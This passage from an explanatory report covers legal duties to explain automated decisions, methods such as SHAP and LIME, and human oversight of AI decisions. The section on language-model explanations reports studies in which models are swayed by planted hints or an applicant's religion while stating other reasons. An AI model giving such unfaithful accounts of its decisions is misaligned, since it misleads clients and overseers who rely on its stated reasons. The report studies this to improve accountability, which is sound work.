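The state's draft rules would close this gap. The August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a business to give the principal reasons for a decision in specific terms. The business could cite "credit score and length of employment", but citing its "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. It would also have to disclose any score that a reason rested on, and any inference about the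 client, along with the data behind that inference. In one of the department's examples, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one. The notice has to state that the tenant got a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on their rental history and credit score. The department revised the draft in October, so the final wording may differ.

Another example shows that a reason can be specific without being good. An automated system rejects a home insurance claim, and the reasons in the sample notice are the client's past claims and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims based on your geographic location". A client who reads this knows which factors counted, but might well ask what future claims have to do with whether the insurer owes them money for this one. The department cautions that its examples don't imply that the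 reasons in them are appropriate or lawful.

Refused borrowers would get less explanation than the tenant. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice of reasons doesn't also have to send Colorado's, as long as it adds the information about the system and the client's rights. The borrower might therefore see only a list of factors, without the inferences behind them.

California's rules give clients a right of access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a client who asks can learn the specific purpose of the system, how it processed their information (including the parameters and the output), how the business used that output, and how it will use it in future decisions. These disclosures are closer to the expert's list in the Austrian case than anything in Colorado's act. Unlike Colorado's notice, the right doesn't depend on an adverse outcome. But the client must know to ask,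 and the right exists only if the technology substantially replaced human decision-making.

| Law | When the client gets an explanation | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, after an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied; a counterfactual may be enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, probably not before December 2027 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
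| US credit law | After a refusal, automatically or on request | The principal reasons, as a list of factors |
| Colorado's act | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | The decision and the technology's role; the August draft adds the principal reasons |
| California's rules | On request | How the system processed the client's information, the output, and its use |

None of these laws clearly requires a business to justify its rule to the client, and none always requires it to say what would have led to a different decision. Colorado's August draft comes close to requiring the latter in two situations. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, the business must disclose that fact. In a sample notice, for example, a home buyer learns that their income is above a grant programme's $75,000 limit. If the business refused because information was missing, it must list the information it needed.

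### Objections to explaining

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects on trade-secret grounds to a part of Colorado's October draft that would let consumers obtain the final score or prediction about them. The objection is made because scores often come from proprietary models, and outsiders could use the scores to work out a model's logic. Crenshaw wants businesses to disclose only the categories of data behind a score.

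The risk is real for simple models. In the example, an applicant with two missed payments might learn that they needed an income of €3,600, and another with one missed payment that they needed €2,800. By comparing letters, they could work out that each missed payment raises the required income by €800. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs would take far more letters to reconstruct. A competitor that copied the lender's formula would still lack the repayment records needed to tell whether it worked well or to keep it up to date.

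The approach in the Austrian case also protects real secrets without relying on the business's word, because an authority or court sees the information first. Colorado's act lets the business withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer it is doing so. The consumer can't check the claim and may not be able to tell whether the missing information would have mattered. Under Crenshaw's own proposal, the applicant in the example would learn only that the lender used "income" and "payment history", which they could have guessed.

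If clients know what a model rewards, some will lie about it. An applicant who learns that an income of €3,600 is enough may claim to earn that much, but the lender can check by asking for payslips. If applicants respond by paying their bills on time, the lender gains better borrowers. The harder cases involve facts that clients can change honestly without changing the risk. Somebody who borrows from relatives to avoid a missed payment keeps a clean record but is no more able to repay.

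Such cases justify some secrecy, particularly about fraud. Colorado's act excuses a business from giving explanations that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. But such cases don't justify refusing all explanation. A model that applicants could defeat by learning one fact about it is already fragile, and the people most determined to defeat it may find that fact anyway by applying repeatedly under different names.

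Explanations cost money because somebody has to write them, check them and answer the clients who reply. But American lenders have borne this cost for decades, and software that calculates a score can usually fill in a letter explaining it. Some of the costs that business groups complain about come from other duties. Crenshaw, for instance, objects to a requirement that would give a business 15 days to list every third party that holds the relevant data when the business doesn't hold it itself. Whether or not that is reasonable, a lender doesn't need to trace its data brokers' suppliers to tell an applicant that two missed payments counted against them.

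Small businesses that buy their models have a stronger complaint, because they depend on the developer to tell them how the model works. Colorado's act addresses this by requiring developers to supply the information that deployers reasonably need for their notices. Requiring explanations only on request, as the GDPR and California's rules do, costs businesses even less, partly because some clients with good grounds to object never ask.

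**Models with no short explanation.** A large model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that no short explanation captures. Lawmakers have so far made businesses responsible for this problem. Under the August draft, a business that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome does not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could not use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the reasons behind individual outputs. That might rule out some tools that are more accurate than their replacements, and clients would bear part of the loss.

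The conflict is often milder than it looks, because a business can find a counterfactual without understanding its model. It can raise the applicant's income in small steps, run the model again each time, and note when the decision changes to approval. This works for a model of any complexity, as long as the model has definite inputs and gives the same output for the same input.

An airline's AI agent may meet neither condition. If it refuses a refund after a long chat, there is no single figure that would have changed the outcome had it been higher, and the same chat might end differently on a second run. The airline can still point to the fare rule that excludes the refund, which the passenger can read and dispute. For many passengers, this justification will be more useful than any account of the model. But it explains why the airline stands by the refusal, and the agent may have refused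 for another reason. An airline that could offer only this justification would struggle to show that it had described the procedure "actually applied".

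## Whether explanations are accurate and help clients judge

A business can comply with the law and send a clear, specific explanation that is still wrong about what its system did. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. A lender with a simple scorecard can take the reasons directly from the formula, but a lender with a complex model needs another source, such as software that probes the model or a language model's description of its own decision.

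Even a faithful explanation may not help clients judge a decision. It helps only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right decisions and how often they accept wrong ones.

### How software ranks the factors

An *after-the-fact* method explains a model that is already trained. It changes the inputs, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Two well-known methods, SHAP and LIME, can explain the same decision differently, as a small invented model shows.

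The model starts everyone at 50 points, and the lender approves anyone with at least 40. The model subtracts 4 points for an income below €3,000 a month, 6 points for more than one missed payment, and a further 20 points if both are true. An applicant who earns €2,800 a month and has missed two payments scores 20, so the lender refuses the application.

SHAP divides a model's prediction among the factors behind it, using a method the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint profit among partners according to what each contributes.

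1. The software picks someone to compare the applicant with, say a person who earns €3,500 and has missed one payment. That person scores 50, which leaves a gap of 30 points to explain.
2. It swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time. If income goes first, the score falls by 4, and the missed payments then take off another 26.
3. It repeats this in every other order. If the missed payments go first, they take off 6, and income then takes off 24.
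4. It averages the results. Income accounts for 14 points (the average of 4 and 24) and missed payments for 16 (the average of 26 and 6).

Dozens of factors can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so the software uses shortcuts. It also usually compares the applicant with many people, not just one.

LIME works differently.

1. The software makes up a large number of applicants who resemble the real one.
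2. It runs the model on each of them.
3. It fits a simple formula to the scores, counting the closest matches most heavily.
4. It reports the weights in that formula as the importance of each factor.

Suppose the made-up applicants earn between €2,600 and €2,990. None of them crosses the €3,000 line, so income doesn't affect their scores, and LIME gives all the weight to missed payments. If the incomes ranged up to €4,000, LIME would give income some weight too.

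SHAP therefore ranks the two factors almost equally, while LIME on the narrow setting shows that only one matters. Neither result is wrong, because SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for someone else, while LIME describes how the output changes when the applicant's own facts change a little. Two runs of SHAP can also give different results if they compare the applicant with different people.

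Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that both methods assume a linear structure. This means the methods describe the score as a sum of separate contributions, whereas in this model 20 of the points depend on the combination of low income and missed payments. An applicant who learned that low income had lowered the score by 14 points might conclude that a pay rise would raise it only to 34, below the 40 needed for approval. But earning €3,000 would raise it to 44, and the lender would approve the loan.

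The software may also make up implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job. The training data included no such people, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

As with counterfactuals, a lender could pick whichever list suited it unless it chose the method in advance. It could also limit this choice by reporting only factors that stay near the top of the list when the method's settings change.

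### Why a language model may give the wrong reasons

When an insurer asks a language model to assess a claim and explain the result, the explanation is more text generated by the same model. The model has learned from many human explanations what a plausible reason for a refusal looks like, but nothing forces the reasons it writes to match the computation that produced its answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer, but it may omit other influences.

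Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers plant one and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it or that it came from a leaked answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young used a second language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

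It did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen that option before. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall. Young's test was modelled on a 2025 test at Anthropic by Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit. Even at that rate, the reasoning for about a quarter of the influenced answers left out the hint.

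Clients usually see only the final answer, which is less likely than the reasoning to mention a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

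A keyword search is crude, and it is more likely to find a mention of the hint in the reasoning than in the final answer because the reasoning is much longer. The models were also instructed to choose an option, not to explain their choice, so a short answer that omits the hint isn't necessarily a false explanation. But a business that keeps only the final text discards much of the evidence about how its system reached a decision.

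Planted hints are also artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined hidden influences on decisions much closer to those that clients face, including loan approvals. The researchers made two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, differing in one respect, and compared the model's decisions and stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. Where that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

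In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. The rejected applicant would have received a sensible explanation about debt and would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

Mayne and colleagues make the case for the defence. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models make and explain decisions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or a person earned over $50,000. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

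gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, their error rate would fall from 30% to 21%, a gain of 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those another model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

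But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car go straight on and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

So a language model's reasons are informative, but not enough for a client to rely on them in any single case. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and the rates for current models may be better or worse. A business would have to test its own system to find out.

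### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Explanations tend to raise trust. Across 90 studies, the explainability of an AI system had a moderate positive correlation with people's trust in it. That doesn't show whether people place the extra trust in the right decisions, and early experiments gave reasons to doubt that they do. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no real information as when they were genuine. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

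Spillner, Ringe and colleagues reported a similar problem in August 2025 in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their 283 online participants each predicted whether 15 real university students would drop out, using data such as grades, family background and debts. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

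One group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations. The other groups also saw which facts had most influenced each suggestion, either highlighted in the data, in a bar chart or in written text. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
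| Everyone | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

People without AI experience who read the text followed the AI about three times in four, almost regardless of whether it was right. They accepted wrong suggestions more often than any other group. Experienced participants did better with the text, but the bar chart seems to have misled them, since they switched more often when the AI was wrong.

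Spillner and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis, and they did not run statistical tests on the split between right and wrong suggestions for each group. Each participant saw only four wrong suggestions, so the figures for small groups could easily be off by several points. The groups with text and bar charts used a real model, while the other two saw suggestions the researchers had fixed in advance, so comparisons between formats are partly comparisons between two systems. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between experienced and inexperienced readers of the same text.

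Many participants hardly read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them, and 87% of the people who were shown it did not follow it. That explanation was for the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

The wider evidence suggests that explanations improve accuracy only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases. AI advice with an explanation improved their performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, enough to move an average participant to about the 70th percentile. But compared with AI advice alone, adding an explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move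 an average participant to about the 54th percentile. This added effect was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk.

Even the small gain may not reflect better judgement. If an AI is right more often than its users, they will become more accurate by accepting more of its suggestions, right or wrong. The participants who judged the students were right 65.5% of the time alone and 72.3% with the AI's help, no better than the AI's own 73%.

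Raees and Papangelis reviewed people's acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. They list explanations based on factors or on similar examples among the measures that had no effect. They also list some that helped, such as getting people to think harder before accepting the advice or offering them a second opinion.

A *contrastive* explanation gives the reasons for choosing one action over a particular alternative and leaves out anything irrelevant to that choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared these explanations with full ones in an online experiment. The 104 participants included in the analysis read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Those given contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0) and the drone (3.67, compared with 3.17) more than those given full explanations.

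But participants who got no explanation gave ratings in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation produced significantly different ratings from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people with no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people with a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The experiment measured trust and belief, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people catch mistakes.

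Explanations may be more persuasive when they give ranges instead of single figures. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations. Participants relied on the AI significantly more than a group without explanations only when the counterfactuals gave ranges and the participants could see all the relevant facts. A lender might therefore seem more convincing if it cited an income "between €3,600 and €4,200" instead of "€3,600", but this would help clients only when the decision was right.

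### From users to clients

Most of these experiments tested *users*, people who see an AI's suggestion and decide whether to follow it. Some clients are in the same position, such as a passenger whose airline's AI agent recommends a flight or a company that receives an AI-drafted tax opinion. The findings should apply fairly well to these clients, although they have more at stake than participants judging strangers.

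A refused borrower is in a different position from the people in the experiments. The bank has already decided, and the refusal stands unless the borrower acts. Several differences could make such a client a better or worse judge than the participants were.

Refused clients will probably read the letter more carefully than approved ones. Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't, and a refused client usually disagrees with the decision from the start. The greater concern may be clients who get the loan at too high an interest rate and are too relieved to study the letter.

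Clients also know things about themselves that no participant could. Someone who has never missed a payment can see immediately that a letter citing two missed payments is wrong. But clients know little about other applicants, so they can't easily tell whether missed payments are a good reason to expect default.

Clients who are refused want the refusal to be a mistake, so they may reject a good explanation as readily as a bad one. An experiment in which participants judge other people's cases can't show this.

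The percentages from the student experiment therefore don't predict how many clients would accept a wrong refusal. But clients probably face the same risk of being persuaded by fluent text whether or not the decision is right, because the text is hard for them to check. The risk may be greatest for clients with little experience of AI.

A lender could study this by sending clients randomly assigned versions of its letter. It could then re-examine a sample of the decisions, including ones nobody contested, to see whether a new letter discourages objections to right decisions or to wrong ones.

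### What would make explanations useful

A business should test whether its explanations are faithful before it sends them, because clients can't do so themselves. If a lender is about to tell an applicant that an income of €3,600 would have led to approval, it can rerun the model with that income to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same test to language models, checking whether the change a model proposes reverses that model's own prediction. It also examines how small the change is and whether it involves evidence that people consider relevant.

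The lender should also change facts that the explanation does not mention. Arcuschin and colleagues detected the influence of religion this way, and nobody could have found it by reading the explanations. The lender doesn't have to test every possible fact for every client. Arcuschin and colleagues' method starts with small samples and drops unpromising candidates early, which cut the number of model runs by about a third.

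*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made human participants better at predicting how a model would answer altered questions. A borrower who could predict how a lender's model would respond to a changed application could plan a second one. But the explanations also made participants more confident, and a borrower who is confident in a misleading explanation may be worse off than one who got no explanation.

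An explanation should also contain facts that the client can check. An applicant told only "payment history" has nothing to compare with their own records, but one told that "payments due on 3 March and 3 June did not arrive" can check a bank statement in minutes.

Experiments modestly support this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult an AI's explanation and the evidence behind its advice. Those who used the explanations more were more inclined to rely on the AI, while those who used the evidence were less inclined to rely on it. One participant wrote that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

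The link with explanations was weak, though, with a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. People who are less inclined to rely on an AI also may not be better at catching its errors.

Finally, the client needs to be able to act on the explanation, for example by correcting a record, sending a missing payslip or paying off a particular debt. This requirement has the least evidence behind it. In Haag's analysis, counterfactual explanations, which seem best suited to guiding action, had almost no effect on performance (−0.02 standard deviations). But the participants were classifying cases, so they didn't need to know how to change an outcome. Haag suggests that hypothetical reasoning may be more useful in tasks that involve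 exploring or learning, which are closer to what a refused borrower has to do.

The business also has to know what the client wanted before it can suggest a useful action. In one of Winikoff's pancake scenarios, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may be what participants wanted to know, and they preferred the full explanation. A lender could likewise explain why it refused £20,000 to a borrower who would have been happy with £12,000. It could avoid this by asking the borrower which alternative they had in mind.

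Sometimes no action would help, for instance because the lender doesn't lend to businesses less than two years old. The lender should tell the client that too, so that the client can apply elsewhere instead of spending months improving a credit record that didn't cause the refusal.

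## Human oversight before a decision takes effect

Clients who can't tell whether an explanation is accurate may settle for knowing that a person checked the decision. Many businesses offer this assurance, and several laws treat a decision differently if a person took a real part in it. But an overseer who can change a system's decisions can introduce errors as well as correct them, so it isn't obvious that clients are better off with one.

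### Forms of oversight

A business can arrange oversight in at least four ways:

- *Approval*: no decision takes effect until a person accepts it.
- *Monitoring*: the system decides while a person watches and can step in.
- *Sampling*: a person checks some of the decisions, often after they have taken effect.
- *Rule-setting*: people decide in advance what the system may do and don't look at individual decisions.

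An airline could use all of these for one AI agent. It might let the agent refund up to £200 without approval, require an employee to approve anything larger, have a supervisor watch the total refunded each hour, and read fifty chats a week.

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces physician oversight in stages. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

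This order makes sense because the early approvals produce evidence about whether approval is still needed. But 100 patients don't provide much evidence. A system that makes a serious error in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of handling 100 patients without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a first stage with no observed errors can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. After 500 cases with no observed errors, the rate could still be nearly 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only 40% of them, the error rate after the first stage could be as high as 7.5%. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and this restriction may protect patients as much as the physician does.

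### What the law counts as real involvement

A person can approve a decision with almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, using a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna said that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. But an insurer could use an AI model in the same process and truthfully tell its clients that a doctor had signed every refusal.

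Legal tests of human involvement, such as California's three conditions on understanding, analysis and authority, try to exclude cases like this.

The act passed by the Colorado General Assembly sets a stricter standard for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. A clerk who read only an AI summary of an applicant's payslips would probably not meet this standard. However, the standard applies when a client asks for reconsideration after an adverse outcome, not before the decision takes effect.

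Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to approve individual decisions, except in some biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. These duties start in December 2027.

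Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A business may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The restriction doesn't apply if a human is genuinely involved in the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require that human to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture is not enough. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

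In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. In Case C-634/21, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ roughly how its scoring worked but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

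The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could say it had not decided anything. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a business can break it even if no client objects.

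The judges gave no figure for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. A lender whose clerk agrees with an outside agency's score 97% of the time would therefore be taking a risk. If the lender calculates the score itself, the only issue is whether the clerk's role is more than token.

The UK has relaxed its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions as long as the business tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations specifying what that means.

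| Law | What the person must have or do | What follows for the client |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Understand the output, analyse it with other information, have authority | The client loses the notice and the right to opt out |
| Colorado's act | Also have training, look at primary evidence, not default to the output | The client gets the reconsideration that the act promises |
| EU AI Act | Be able to interpret, override and stop the system | The client's other rights stay the same |
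| GDPR | Have authority and competence, consider all relevant data | Article 22 no longer applies |
| UK act | Be meaningfully involved | The safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply |

None of these tests measures whether the overseer improves the decisions. Under California's rules, the GDPR and the UK act, a client can therefore lose rights because an overseer meets every condition, even if that overseer misses most errors.

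### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would have replaced people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which businesses may make them. It would also have let a business treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

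European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seemed to agree at first. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft*.

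The change then came back in a weaker form in a text that the Council of the EU circulated in May, which rewrites Article 22 but keeps the "right not to be subject" wording. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, explains that this preserves the prohibition in principle from the SCHUFA case. The sentence about contracts remains only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself. Barczentewicz regrets this, calling the sentence the Commission's most useful clarification. That view has some merit, because an online lender that approves small loans in seconds could always hire people to do it slowly, so a strict reading of "necessary" might rule out a service that borrowers want.

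The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament should agree its own position in February, and the two can negotiate only after that. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's position on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so the May wording may not be the latest. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

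The wording matters less to clients than one might think from the argument over it, because the Commission's proposal and the May text both keep the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision in contract cases. The wording could change how often a business has to involve a person before it decides.

### When checking removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Overseers catch and correct a share *c* of the wrong decisions, but also spoil a share *w* of the right ones by changing them. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

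e × c > (1 − e) × w

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added, both as a share of all decisions.

If a system gets 5% of 1,000 decisions wrong, it makes 50 errors. Overseers who catch 40% of them correct 20. If they also spoil 3% of the 950 right decisions, they add 28.5 errors on average, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5. This happens even though the overseers are much more likely to change a wrong decision than a right one, because they see 19 right decisions for every wrong one.

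The table shows what the same overseers would do with better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Errors without checking | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27.0 | 87.0 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 27.9 | 69.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

They fix as many errors as they add when *e* equals *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), which is about 7% here. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, they more than triple the number of errors.

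Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. At an error rate of 5%, checking is still worthwhile if each error the overseers remove would have done at least 1.4 times as much harm as each one they add (28.5 ÷ 20). That could easily be true if they mostly approve valid claims that the system would have refused and occasionally pay an invalid one. An insurer could limit overseers to these two kinds of change by letting them pay a claim that the system would refuse, but not refuse one that it would pay. Clients who make claims could then never lose from the check, though the insurer might raise premiums to cover the extra payments.

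A business can find out its own *c* and *w* by planting cases with known answers in the overseers' queue. A lender can't do this with forecasts about the applicants it refuses, but it can plant a file in which the system has misread a payslip and see which overseers notice the error.

### How well overseers perform

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers catch discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

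The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the AI. So even an overseer who notices a problem may not think it is their job to correct it.

Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI strongly favored one group, participants followed it in up to 90% of cases. In both experiments the bias showed up across many decisions, so an overseer who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing it.

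Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Some of that gap is the benefit of good advice, and because the trial had no group working without AI, it doesn't show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway.

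The design of the checking task also affects how well people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A claims handler who can approve a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to override it is in much the same position. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

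Overseers have done better in some real workplaces. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in an American county who use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may be why they did better than people in experiments, who usually see only the information the system uses.

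The best-known overall estimate comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. AI has improved much more since then than people have, so there are probably now more decisions that adding a person makes worse.

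### False assurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

1. The policies permit the use of risky or disputed algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them.
3. So the condition makes the algorithms acceptable without making them safe.

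Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to businesses. An employee's involvement can free a Californian lender from giving applicants notice. If that employee catches few errors, the applicants lose a right to information and get little in return. The assurance of human oversight may also persuade the lender's managers that they needn't test the model as carefully.

The weak point is step 2, which holds for some kinds of oversight more than others. The county staff who were not misled by the faulty scores did roughly what overseers are supposed to do under such policies. But Green's argument doesn't require overseers to fail everywhere, only that policymakers assume, without checking, that oversight works. Green proposes that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny.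 A business has no voters to answer to, though a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish objects that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and they had to take control in an emergency.

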